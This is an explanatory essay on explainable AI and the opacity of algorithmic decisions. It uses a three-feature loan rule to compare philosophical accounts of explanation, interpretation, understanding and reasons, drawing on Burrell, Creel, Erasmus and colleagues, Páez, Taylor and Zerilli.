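# Explaining and Interpreting Opaque Algorithmic Decisions

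## What makes an algorithmic decision opaque

Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use computer models to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output, even when they can inspect every number inside. The field that tries to explain such outputs is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) or interpretability research. It belongs mostly to computer science but partly to philosophy. As Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea*, what counts as interpretable depends on what explanation and understanding are.

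The field grew up alongside machine learning, in which a computer extracts a procedure from data. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, contains a "right to explanation" for automated decisions, although Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, notes that scholars dispute how far it goes. Interest has since spread to the companies that build the largest models, and by September 2026 every frontier laboratory had a team working out what its own AI was doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where one of those teams publishes, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

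### Models, features and parameters

A model is a procedure that takes an input and returns an output. The input consists of features, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as input variables. A model that values houses might use the number of bedrooms, the number of bathrooms and the age of the building as features, and return a price. A model that scores borrowers uses facts about the applicant and returns an estimated chance of repayment. Lipton (2018) explains in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that automating a decision requires a further rule to turn the output into an action, such as discarding a message once a spam filter's confidence passes some threshold. A lender can set a cut-off in the same way.

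A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A linear model multiplies each feature by its own parameter, called a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Logistic regression then converts that sum into a probability. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models using logistic regression, and Lipton reports that it cites interpretability as a reason. The models' features include the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio and their number of late payments.

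A programmer can choose such numbers by hand, or write a rule with no weights at all, such as "refuse anyone with more than three late payments". Anyone who later questions a refusal can find the line responsible and ask its writer what it was for. In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, developers instead collect labelled examples, such as past borrowers' features with a label recording whether each one repaid. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs closely match the labels, and the lender then applies the model to people whose labels nobody knows yet. According to Beisbart and Räz, the creators of a learned algorithm decide only how it learns to make predictions, rather than deciding the predictions themselves as they would with a rule-based algorithm.

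This kind of training picks up whatever correlations the examples contain. Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on them might label every orange object a basketball and still score well on new pictures from the same source. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model relies on anything sensible, which is one practical reason to want to know how it reaches its outputs.

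Neural networks cause most of the trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as layers of connected units, called neurons because they are loosely inspired by brain cells, in which each connection has a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, the algorithm adjusts some of these weights. Nobody specifies what the intermediate layers should respond to. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. (Engineers call these internal patterns "features", the same word they use for input variables.) Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing" such a system more than designing its behaviour.

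### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Opacity is a relation between a person and a system, as Müller stresses, so we can ask to whom a decision is opaque and what prevents them from understanding it. The usual starting point is Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which covers systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring and distinguishes three obstacles to understanding.

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A bank may tell a customer only that "the system has decided", although its staff could find out the grounds. Disclosing those grounds would remove the opacity. Müller calls this shallow opacity and treats it as a matter of power, since the party that could supply a justification chooses not to.

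Another source of opacity is technical illiteracy. If a bank published its code, most of its customers could not read it. Education would help, and so would an expert who reads the code for them.

Burrell's remaining form of opacity comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which people use it. Training optimises over very many dimensions at once, and the result need not follow steps that match human reasoning. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a recruitment system that rejects an applicant. The system may combine work experience, grades, age, gender and health record, and the decision may depend on an interaction among them that doesn't correspond to any single line of the CV. Disclosure and technical training don't remove this obstacle, because the engineers who built the system face it too.

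The obstacles often coincide, as when a credit model is secret from the customer, unreadable to the branch manager and too large for its own developers to follow. The typology is still in use. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which deals mainly with military AI, adopts Burrell's point that a system may be understandable in principle yet opaque in practice to the person operating it. Müller goes further and proposes a class of "deep opacity", in which even expert analysts' best efforts could not reveal what a system might do. That is a strong claim about any particular model, and much current research is done in the hope that it is false of neural networks. Even when a model is very opaque, a regulator can question the people who chose the training data, the quantity to predict and the cut-off.

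### Open to inspection and still not understood

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its language model Kimi K3 for anyone to download, run and adapt, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take a person about 89,000 years to read at one per second, nonstop. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes such a model as "at bottom, an enormous collection of numbers". Those numbers are public, but the article adds that such a release can leave the training data and the history of development obscure.

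Beisbart and Räz write that even scientists who know every parameter of a deep network do not understand its dynamics, because they cannot easily match the activity of its neurons to anything people recognise in the data. Peters borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for a system like this, in which every operation can be computed and inspected but the whole remains obscure. Activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces while processing a particular input, are similarly obscure. Anthropic can record them for its own model, Claude, but its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that people cannot easily decode them.

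A model's size affects its opacity more than its type does. Under Lipton's strictest test, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. A short decision tree passes, as does a linear model with a handful of weights. Models like these, which people can read directly, are called inherently interpretable. But a linear model with thousands of features fails, as does a long list of rules, and Lipton argues that either could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The common view that linear models are clear and neural networks are not is therefore only a rule of thumb.

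A person can have all the numbers and still not understand a program. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) explains what that person lacks by separating three things that one can know about a program.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Neural networks typically lack it. Given the weights and an image, an engineer could trace each neuron's response through a smaller network and predict the final classification, yet still be unable to say why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. Engineers usually know the training algorithm well but not the one it produces.

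*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same mathematical model with two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. Those cosmologists knew the algorithm but were wrong about what the code did.

*Run transparency* is knowledge of a program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. In one of Creel's examples, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, which studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal. Creel also discusses the risk scores some courts use, which count a defendant's earlier arrests. Where police arrest members of one race more often for the same conduct, the scores are skewed too, and an auditor has to know how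 the data was collected to find the skew.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A bank's analysts might know their scoring formula in full but not know that a clerk mistyped one applicant's income. To find out what went wrong, the applicant would need the record of that run, because an explanation of the formula would not reveal the typing error.

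### One decision or the whole model

Researchers also sort explanations by how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as one refusal. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over its whole range of inputs, or on average across a set of cases. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives examples of both. One local method is to change one feature of a case, hold the rest fixed and record how the output changes. One global method is to shuffle the values of one feature across a dataset and measure how much the model's error grows.

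Global accounts of a model and local accounts of single decisions can't replace each other. A feature may matter a great deal on average but have made no difference to a particular applicant's result. Tracing a single case may also reveal little about the model as a whole. Creel asks whether a model would count as transparent if the only path anyone could trace through it were the one that immediately produced an error message. According to Molnar's *Scope of Interpretability*, a local account can be more accurate than a global one, because a model whose overall behaviour is very irregular may be close to linear around one case. But that local account may be quite wrong about an applicant whose circumstances differ.

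Both methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after training and is not part of the computation that produced the output. Both are also what Molnar calls model-agnostic, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Other methods read the weights or activations of a particular type of model.

### The loan example

A very small lending rule makes it possible to check what such methods deliver. The lender records three features of each applicant, and each feature is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

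- A: income above the lender's threshold
- B: a long credit history
- C: low debt

The lender approves the loan if and only if A and (B or C), meaning that the applicant must have sufficient income and also a long credit history, low debt, or both. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant.

| A (income) | B (history) | C (low debt) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
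| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

The lender refuses applicant (1,0,0), who has an income above the threshold, a short credit history, and debt that is not low.

This rule is useful as an example because the reader can see it and check any proposed explanation of the refusal against it. The applicant cannot see the rule and knows only her own three values and the answer she received. An explanation method cannot see it either, but it can submit other inputs and collect the outputs. Here it could try all eight possible inputs and reproduce the full table. With thirty yes-or-no features, the table would have more than a billion rows, so in realistic cases a method has to work from a sample.

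Even the complete table would not show how the lender's computer reaches its decisions. Suppose that instead of using "and" and "or", the computer gives two points for income, one for a long history and one for low debt, and approves at three points or more. It would make the same eight decisions. A programmer might have written the original rule, and a training algorithm might have derived the weights 2, 1 and 1 from old repayment records, but an observer testing the system from outside could never tell which of the two the lender was running.

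A loan applicant asks why the lender turned her down. She may want to know what produced the refusal or what could justify it. Whether a model has reasons of its own to give her is a separate question. Her credit history was short and her debt was not low. The lender's reply might cite either fact, both, or the rule that made them count.

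## The difference between explaining and interpreting

Such a reply could count as explaining the refusal or as interpreting it, depending on who is using the words. Computer scientists, philosophers of science and historians all distinguish explaining from interpreting or understanding, but they do so in different ways, so a decision that counts as explained in one usage may not in another.

### Readable models and second accounts

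Many machine learning researchers call a model "interpretable" if people can read it directly, as they can the lending rule, and "explainable" if it needs a post-hoc account. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin relies on this distinction when she argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

Usage is not settled. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton complains that researchers call their models interpretable without defining the term. He treats post-hoc accounts and transparency as two kinds of interpretability, and he describes three forms of transparency. One is the strict test of working through the whole calculation by hand. Another is *decomposability*, where each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. The third is *algorithmic transparency*, where people understand the training procedure well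 enough to prove, for example, that it will reach a unique solution. Even a parameter with an obvious meaning can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Other writers use the two words differently. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) defines interpretability as how well people can understand a model or decision, and explanation as any way of conveying information about it. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) treats all of explainable AI as part of interpretability research. So a company that advertises an "interpretable" credit model may mean that the model is small, or only that another program produces commentary on it.

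Mittelstadt and colleagues also doubt that most of the field's explanations resemble what people ordinarily mean by the word. They are typically simplified models fitted to a complicated one, which makes them more like Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but wrong at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where an approximation fails can use it safely, but it may mislead a loan applicant who receives it as "the explanation" and probably doesn't know its limits.

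### Causes and meanings

A much older contrast comes from the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911), who held that the natural sciences look for causal explanations based on laws, whereas the human sciences (the humanities and social sciences) try to understand the meaning of what people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he developed the distinction in an 1894 essay, where explaining uses only the intellect and understanding draws on all the powers of the mind. Around 1900 he gave interpretation a larger role, arguing that introspection is not enough and that we come to understand people, ourselves included, by interpreting what they have said, made and done in its historical setting. He still thought that economists might find causal laws of growth, but that nobody would find a law of human progress as a whole.

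The debate continued through Max Weber, Karl Popper and Carl Hempel, and Apel (1984), in *Understanding and Explanation*, took up one of its best-known later contributions, Georg Henrik von Wright's *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). Raatikainen, in *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, sets out von Wright's argument. Von Wright accepted Hempel's view that to explain an event causally is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. He denied that human action fits this pattern, and offered the "practical syllogism" in its place:

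- An agent intends to bring about some result.
- The agent believes that this will not happen without a certain action.
- So the agent sets about the action.

A loan officer who decides by hand might intend to keep losses down and believe that she can't do so unless she turns away people with neither a long credit history nor low debt. So she turns away an applicant who has neither. We can then understand the refusal as something she did for a purpose, without citing a law that connects intentions with refusals.

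Von Wright concluded that the officer's intention does not cause her action. He argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that here we can verify that she has the intention and belief only by verifying that she acts on them, and vice versa. This is the weakest part of his case. Donald Davidson had already answered such arguments in 1963 by pointing out that causation holds between events, and that a logical connection between two *descriptions* of events doesn't prevent one event from causing the other. Raatikainen adds that philosophers of science have largely given up the assumption that causal explanations need laws. On the interventionist theory, one thing causes another if changing the first by an intervention would have changed the second. A king who declares war because he believes his neighbour is about to invade would not have declared it without that belief,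 so the belief is a cause. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) goes further and concludes that the practical syllogism is itself a lawlike causal principle.

If these critics are right, an account of someone's aims can also be a causal explanation. It still differs from an account in terms of nerve signals or weights, because it shows why the action seemed worth doing to that person. That difference matters once a lender uses a trained model to make the decision. If a training algorithm derived the weights from old repayment records, perhaps no officer ever held a belief about short histories and high debts. The managers had aims when they chose repayment as the quantity to predict, and a practical syllogism can make sense of that choice, but it cannot show why credit history has the weight it does.

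### Interpretation as something people do to explanations

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that complexity doesn't make anything less explainable, drawing on theories of explanation that philosophers of science developed long before deep learning. The claim addresses a puzzle about trust. Accurate networks tend to be complex, and people commonly assume that complexity makes a model less explainable. If we also need an explanation to judge whether to trust a model, then the more accurate a network is, the less able we are to judge whether to trust it, even though accuracy should count in its favour.

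On all of these theories, an explanation has three parts. The *explanandum* is the thing to explain, the *explanans* is what explains it, and a *process of explanation* connects them. For the loan, the explanandum is the refusal, the explanans is the rule and the applicant's three values, and the process is deduction.

Erasmus and colleagues apply four models of explanation to one network, an 18-layer image classifier that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to assess breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network sorts mammograms into four categories, from fatty to dense. The developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% of the time in clinical use.

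- *Deductive-nomological.* Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that we explain an event by deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law or something like a law. For the network, the premises list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable class. The classification follows by arithmetic.
- *Inductive-statistical.* Hempel's companion model replaces deduction with probability. A mutated BRCA1 gene makes breast cancer more likely, and so helps to explain why a patient who carries it has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use this model to explain the network's accuracy, with details of the training process as the statistical laws and the training images as the facts.
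- *Causal-mechanical.* For Wesley Salmon, we explain an event by showing how causal processes and their interactions led to it, as when two sound waves of opposite phase meet and cancel out. In the network, the processes are the feeding in of the image and the operations of each layer, and the interactions are the signals between nodes.
- *New mechanist.* Here an explanation identifies the entities and activities that regularly bring something about, as a textbook diagram does for protein synthesis. The network's entities are its nodes and layers, and its activity is signalling. One could carry on down to the circuits of the computer, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need to unless the classification turns out to depend on them.

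Their argument then runs as follows.

1. An account of an output is an explanation if its explanans connects to the explanandum in the way that one of these models requires.
2. Adding true and relevant detail to the explanans does not break the connection.
3. So complexity never turns an explanation into a non-explanation. They call this the indefeasibility thesis.
4. All four models apply to neural networks.
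5. So a network's outputs are explainable, whatever its size.
6. To understand something, a person needs an explanation of it and must also meet some further condition that depends on the person, such as grasping it.
7. Complexity can prevent a person from meeting that condition.
8. So complexity threatens understanding and leaves explainability alone. The remedy is to turn the explanation into one that its audience finds easier to understand.

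Step 2 is easy to defend for deduction. If an event follows from a law L and some facts, and the laws L₁ to Lₙ together entail L, then the event also follows from L₁ to Lₙ and the same facts. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls towards a magnet by saying that magnets attract ferrous metals. If we added the friction of the table, the starting distance and the detailed laws of force, the movement would still follow.

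The step is less secure for statistical explanation. Erasmus and colleagues accept that further facts can lower the probability of the event, and say that the explanation is then less successful but still an explanation. But they say that if the BRCA1 mutation had made cancer less likely, it could not explain a patient's cancer. By that standard, new facts can disqualify a statistical explanation. They might answer that the explanation fails because of the content of those facts, and that added complexity alone would not make it fail.

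They call the remedy in step 8 interpretation. It takes an explanation that someone finds hard to understand and produces one that person can understand more easily. An interpretation can therefore succeed for an engineer and fail for a patient.

A total interpretation changes the explanans, the process and the explanandum. Suppose the applicant receives this note: "x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0; 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 2; totals below 3 return 0; output 0." It correctly explains an output but is useless to her. Replacing every symbol with its meaning, so that "output 0" becomes "the lender refused your application", changes all three parts. A partial interpretation leaves at least one of them unchanged. It may explain the same refusal from a different explanans, such as the "and/or" rule instead of the points, or it may keep the explanans and explanandum and find a shorter deduction between them.

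An explanation is local relative to a more global one if it explains only a subset of the things the other explains. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|. For positive inputs, the simpler f(x) = x explains every output. Similarly, for applicants whose income is above the threshold, the lending rule A and (B or C) reduces to B or C. The shorter rule is enough to explain the decision about this applicant, who had neither B nor C, but it would mislead someone whose income is below the threshold.

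An interpretation can be approximative or isomorphic. An approximative interpretation replaces a complicated function f with a simpler function g whose outputs are close to f's by some measure, such as the sum of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs. An isomorphic interpretation changes the form of f but preserves its structure. For example, replacing the lender's points with the "and/or" rule leaves all eight decisions the same. Approximation is riskier. The rule "approve anyone whose income is above the threshold" agrees with the lender in seven of the eight cases, but it disagrees on (1,0,0), the applicant who is asking.

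Researchers often approximate a network by training a decision tree on its inputs and outputs. A tree can match a network as closely as desired, but trees that match useful networks tend to be very large, and pruning them makes them less accurate. Researchers therefore face another trade-off, this time between accuracy and understanding. Changing the form can help even when nothing is lost or simplified, because a person can understand one version without understanding an equivalent one. For example, someone may understand a sentence in English but not its exact translation.

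### Objections from audience, truth and unity

Suppose the lender's model has a billion weights and the lender sends the applicant all of them. On the deductive model of explanation, the weights, her three values and the cut-off together explain the refusal. A natural objection is that a list of a billion weights explains nothing to anyone.

Pragmatic theories of explanation, of which Bas van Fraassen's from 1980 is the best known, support the objection. They treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question that someone asks in a particular context, often with a contrast in mind. Räz gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", whose answer depends on whether the stress falls on "Adam" or "apple". A refused applicant may want to know why she was refused rather than approved, or which applicants most like her would have succeeded. The answer to the second question is (1,1,0) and (1,0,1),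 each one change away from her. The file of weights determines that answer, but she couldn't extract it from the file. Räz himself denies that the entire history of an output, including the model, the training process and the data, is an explanation, because it is too large for anyone to grasp.

Erasmus and colleagues reply that they can already choose among models of explanation to suit the purpose, and that pragmatists accept the three-part structure and only add to it. Their main reply is that understanding requires an explanation but an explanation doesn't require understanding, since students often have an explanation before they understand it. That is true, but a pragmatist need not deny it. A student's textbook, unlike a billion weights, is at least written for someone to understand. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "explanation", and Erasmus and colleagues' usage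 has the advantage that the lender's letter is still an explanation when a less expert person reads it.

Philip Kitcher and Salmon criticized van Fraassen's pragmatic theory in 1987, arguing that if context decides even which kinds of fact are relevant, we can choose the facts behind an explanation more or less freely. Räz looks for a middle position, in which explanations must be graspable and must also rest on facts. These demands are hard to satisfy together, since we usually make an account graspable by leaving things out or distorting them. He also points out that a contrast can exclude too much. An applicant who asks only which similar people would have succeeded takes the lender's rule for granted, though she may really object to the lender using that rule at all.

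In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Andrés Páez argues that researchers should first settle what it is to understand a model, and only then look for whatever produces that understanding. Philosophers of science traditionally require explanations to be true. Páez thinks explanations of opaque models cannot meet this condition, because nobody can trace the models' decisions to particular causal paths. He holds understanding to a looser standard. A subway map helps passengers understand the network better because it distorts distances and the positions of tunnels. A simplified model of a neural network may likewise be "true enough", in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase, for a particular user and purpose. Páez wants such models to be as faithful as possible and wants their limits made clear.

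He is much less impressed by methods that only vary the inputs and record the outputs. People who rely on them may learn which inputs go with which decisions without learning how the parts of the model depend on one another, and they have little basis for judging whether the pattern will hold on new data. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes measuring understanding by what a person can do, such as predict a system's behaviour in new situations, repair it or game it. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people who saw only counterfactuals about a system's advice did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at identifying the decisive factor or at predicting further advice. People who saw rules got better at identifying the factor but not at predicting, so even a readable explanation can leave people unable to predict what a system will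 do, as Páez requires.

In the same chapter, Páez criticizes Erasmus and colleagues. He considers their thesis trivial if "explanation" means whatever in fact produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means a true account that someone can write down. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded finite lists of particular facts, and Páez takes a set of weights to be such a list. He also rejects the causal models, because nodes exchange numbers and only the hardware transmits anything physical. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* similarly complains that philosophers who borrow theories of scientific explanation neglect the mathematical nature of these systems. Páez also claims that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, since many different settings predict equally well.

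This last claim confuses the many settings that might have fitted the training data with the one the lender uses, which a lender with the file can look up. The objection about laws is better, although Páez weakens it when he says elsewhere in the chapter that a model covers infinitely many inputs and is therefore "akin to a law of nature". The lending rule is one company's policy, not a law of nature, but it determines what would happen to any applicant, which is all we need from it to deduce the refusal.

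Approximations cause more trouble for Erasmus and colleagues. They say that an explanation has to map accurately onto the world, and they define interpretation as producing another explanation. But an approximation is false in some cases, as Páez stresses. The rule "the lender approves anyone with sufficient income" wrongly implies that the lender approved the applicant, whose income was sufficient. For an applicant with all three features, the rule gives the right decision, but it is still a false premise. Erasmus and colleagues could restrict each approximation to the cases where it holds, but someone would have to identify those cases, which may be difficult for a large network.

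Their survey also left out Kitcher's well-known unificationist account, on which complexity does count against an explanation. Kitcher holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, projectiles and tides. A set of patterns explains more if it covers a wider range, needs fewer kinds of premise, and sets stricter rules for filling in the details. Prasetya argues in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022) that the mammogram network does well only on strictness. It classifies only breast images, and deriving its outputs requires a premise for every weight. Prasetya concludes that such networks are not explainable in the unificationist sense.

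In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) answer that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. Kitcher's derivations are deductive arguments, and Prasetya accepts that complexity doesn't undermine those. They add that unification is a property of whole theories and that AI research has some of it, since the 18-layer design behind the mammogram network can also sort everyday images into more than 1,000 categories. Their answer works only if a derivation counts as an explanation whenever it belongs to a set that unifies our beliefs to some degree. Prasetya admits that the boundary is vague, but a derivation that needs a billion premises to reach the eight decisions in the loan example is surely far from unifying anything. Erasmus and Brunet do agree with Prasetya that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are.

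### Applying the distinctions to the loan

Suppose the lender replaces its written rule with a neural network with a billion weights, trained on repayment records, that happens to make the same eight decisions. The applicant gets the same refusal.

| Distinction | Written rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Readable as built, or in need of a second account | Readable | Needs a second account |
| Explaining or interpreting, for Erasmus and colleagues | The rule and her values explain the refusal, and she can probably understand it as it stands | The weights and her values explain the refusal, but she needs an interpretation |
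| Causes or meaning | The rule accounts for the refusal, and its author's aims make sense of it | The weights account for the refusal, and human aims make sense only of the decision to build and use the network |

For Erasmus and colleagues, the network's refusal is already explainable. A machine learning researcher may call it explainable only once someone has built a post-hoc account, and a unificationist like Prasetya would say it isn't explainable at all. The difference matters in practice because, on Erasmus and colleagues' view, a lender that had promised the applicant "an explanation" could keep its promise by sending her the file of weights. To improve her next application, she would need a local interpretation of that file, which would tell her that, with her income, either a long credit history or low debt would have been enough. She still wouldn't know whether anyone had a good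 reason for lending on those terms.

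## Whether a model has reasons for its outputs

Philosophers distinguish several kinds of reason, and the applicant might be asking for any of them. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration someone acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The prospect of less child obesity is a normative reason for the tax, and it may also be her motivating reason. But if she introduces the tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the prospect of less child obesity is still a normative reason for it but not her motivating reason.

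People also act on false beliefs, like the person who jumps into a canal in an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The jumper has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If the canal is frozen and the jumper hasn't noticed, the ice is also a normative reason not to jump, but it can't motivate someone who doesn't know about it.

Other reasons explain an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello to kill her, but she was faithful, so her infidelity can't explain the killing. The fact that he *believes* she was unfaithful does explain it, although he doesn't think about that belief when he decides what to do.

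In the loan example, a normative reason for the refusal might be that people with short credit histories and high debts often fail to repay, if that is true. The weights and the cut-off explain the refusal in the way Othello's state of mind explains the killing. It is still disputed whether there is also a motivating reason, and if so, whose it is.

### Reasons as causes

Suppose a loan officer, deciding without an algorithm, knows that an applicant's credit history is short and also dislikes the applicant's accent. Either would be enough to make her refuse the loan. If she says she refused because of the credit history, what would make her explanation true?

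Donald Davidson argued in a 1963 article that the reason the officer acted on is the one that caused her to act. He held that such a reason combines a favourable attitude towards something with a belief. The officer, for example, wants to avoid bad loans and believes that refusing this applicant will avoid one. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" explains his kneeling by citing a cause. Davidson's article made the causal view the dominant one. His main argument was that anyone who rejects this view must find some other difference between a reason that the officer merely had and the reason for which she refused.

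But attitudes can cause an action without being the person's reasons for it. Suppose the officer wants to refuse and knows that one click would do it, and the thought makes her so nervous that her hand slips and clicks. Her attitudes caused the refusal, but she didn't refuse for a reason. Davidson therefore required the attitudes to cause the action "in the right way", which has proved hard to specify. So even if engineers established that a short credit history caused a model's output, they would not yet have shown that it was the model's reason.

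Davidson treated motivating reasons as mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers now disagree and take them to be facts, or propositions that the agent believes. A short credit history is a fact that lenders' computers can access, but to act for that reason, an agent must be aware of the fact and, on an influential view, must also take it to count in favour of the action. In an example adapted from Warren Quinn, a man who switches on a radio just because he is disposed to, and sees no point in doing it, doesn't seem to be acting for a reason. The same may be true of a network that refuses people with short credit histories because training disposed it to.

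### Why credit history counts

A lender would have approved an applicant's loan if her credit history had been long, so her short history made a difference to the decision, as did her debt. Taylor (2023) points out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that someone who learns this can still reasonably wonder why credit history matters. A long history might show that a person uses credit responsibly. Or it might count only because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably a less fair basis for lending and could entrench existing inequality.

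The table of eight decisions is the same in both cases. The lender could train a new model on the same records with wealth as an extra feature. If credit history then lost most of its weight, that would suggest it had been a proxy for wealth. This would be useful to a regulator, but it would be a finding about borrowers rather than about the original model, which received only a 0 or a 1 for credit history and no information about what the number indicated.

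Some requests for reasons are requests for more detail about causes. In Taylor's other example, YouTube recommends a video promoting a conspiracy theory because it resembles videos the viewer has already watched. Similarity may count in this case because people who watch conspiracy videos are more likely than others to binge, which Taylor describes as a more exploitative reason than similarity alone. That reason is also a further causal fact, about what the company set the algorithm to maximise and what the viewing data contained, and an engineer with access to both could check it.

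### Taylor's argument

Taylor thinks that many requests for explanation ask for something that a machine can't supply. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People want explanations of automated decisions so that they can judge whether the decisions are fair, protect their own interests and look for wider social harm.
2. For some of these purposes they need more than a factor that made a difference. They need the reason why that factor counted.
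3. Reason explanations account for an agent's action by giving the agent's own motivations.
4. An automated system is not an agent of this kind, since it lacks features such as sentience and rationality that normally ground the exchange of reasons.
5. So it is a mistake to ask the system for its reasons, just as it would be a mistake to ask a cloud why it rained on someone.

Taylor recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead.

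Step 2 conflates justification with motivation. Taylor says that we want "the justification and motivation" for a factor's making a difference, but a justification is a normative reason, and a rule can have one even if that reason never motivated anyone. To decide whether counting credit history is fair, the applicant needs to know how well it predicts repayment and whom it excludes. The lender can answer both questions without attributing any motive to its computer. Motives matter more when the complaint is about intent, but such a complaint is against a person, for example someone who chose credit history in order to exclude poor applicants.

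Step 3 is close to a definition, and few philosophers would deny that it holds for motivating reasons. Most replies to Taylor therefore address step 4, arguing either that the reasons could belong to another agent or that the system itself qualifies as one.

Taylor considers the reply that a system might have reasons "by proxy", because its decisions reflect the reasons of the company that uses it. Taylor answers that companies often keep those reasons secret too. That is true, but a court or regulator can order a company to disclose them. A more serious difficulty is that the company's reasons may not cover the individual decision. If a programmer wrote the lending rule, her reasons for including credit history are the lender's reasons for counting it. If a training algorithm derived the weights, nobody had a reason for giving credit history one point and income two. The lender could acquire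 a reason by examining the finished rule and deciding to keep it. If the model had a billion weights, the lender could do this only for the model as a whole, or for patterns someone had found in its behaviour.

### Beliefs and aims as a way to predict

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that we can often explain a model's decision well enough by attributing beliefs and aims to it. The argument builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do.

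We take the physical stance when we predict a thing's behaviour from physical laws and what it is made of. This works for everything but is usually far too slow. We take the design stance when we rely on what the parts are for, as when we predict what a chainsaw will do from a diagram of its moving parts. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. A player who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can narrow its next move to a few good ones without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict this way is an intentional system, and that there is no further question about whether its beliefs are real.

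Zerilli applies this to a neural network that sorts prisoners by their risk of reoffending, with 80 inputs and three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. Its "beliefs" include the facts entered about a prisoner and generalisations acquired in training, such as "if the offence is more serious than 8 out of 10 and the offender is over 21, the risk is high". Anyone who knows a few of these can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will count as low risk. Zerilli suggests that a short list of beliefs may predict many of a system's outputs in practice, citing Dressel and Farid's 2018 work on an American risk tool with 137 variables. Dressel and Farid showed that a person's age and number of previous convictions predict reoffending about as accurately as the tool does, but this doesn't mean that those two facts predict the tool's scores.

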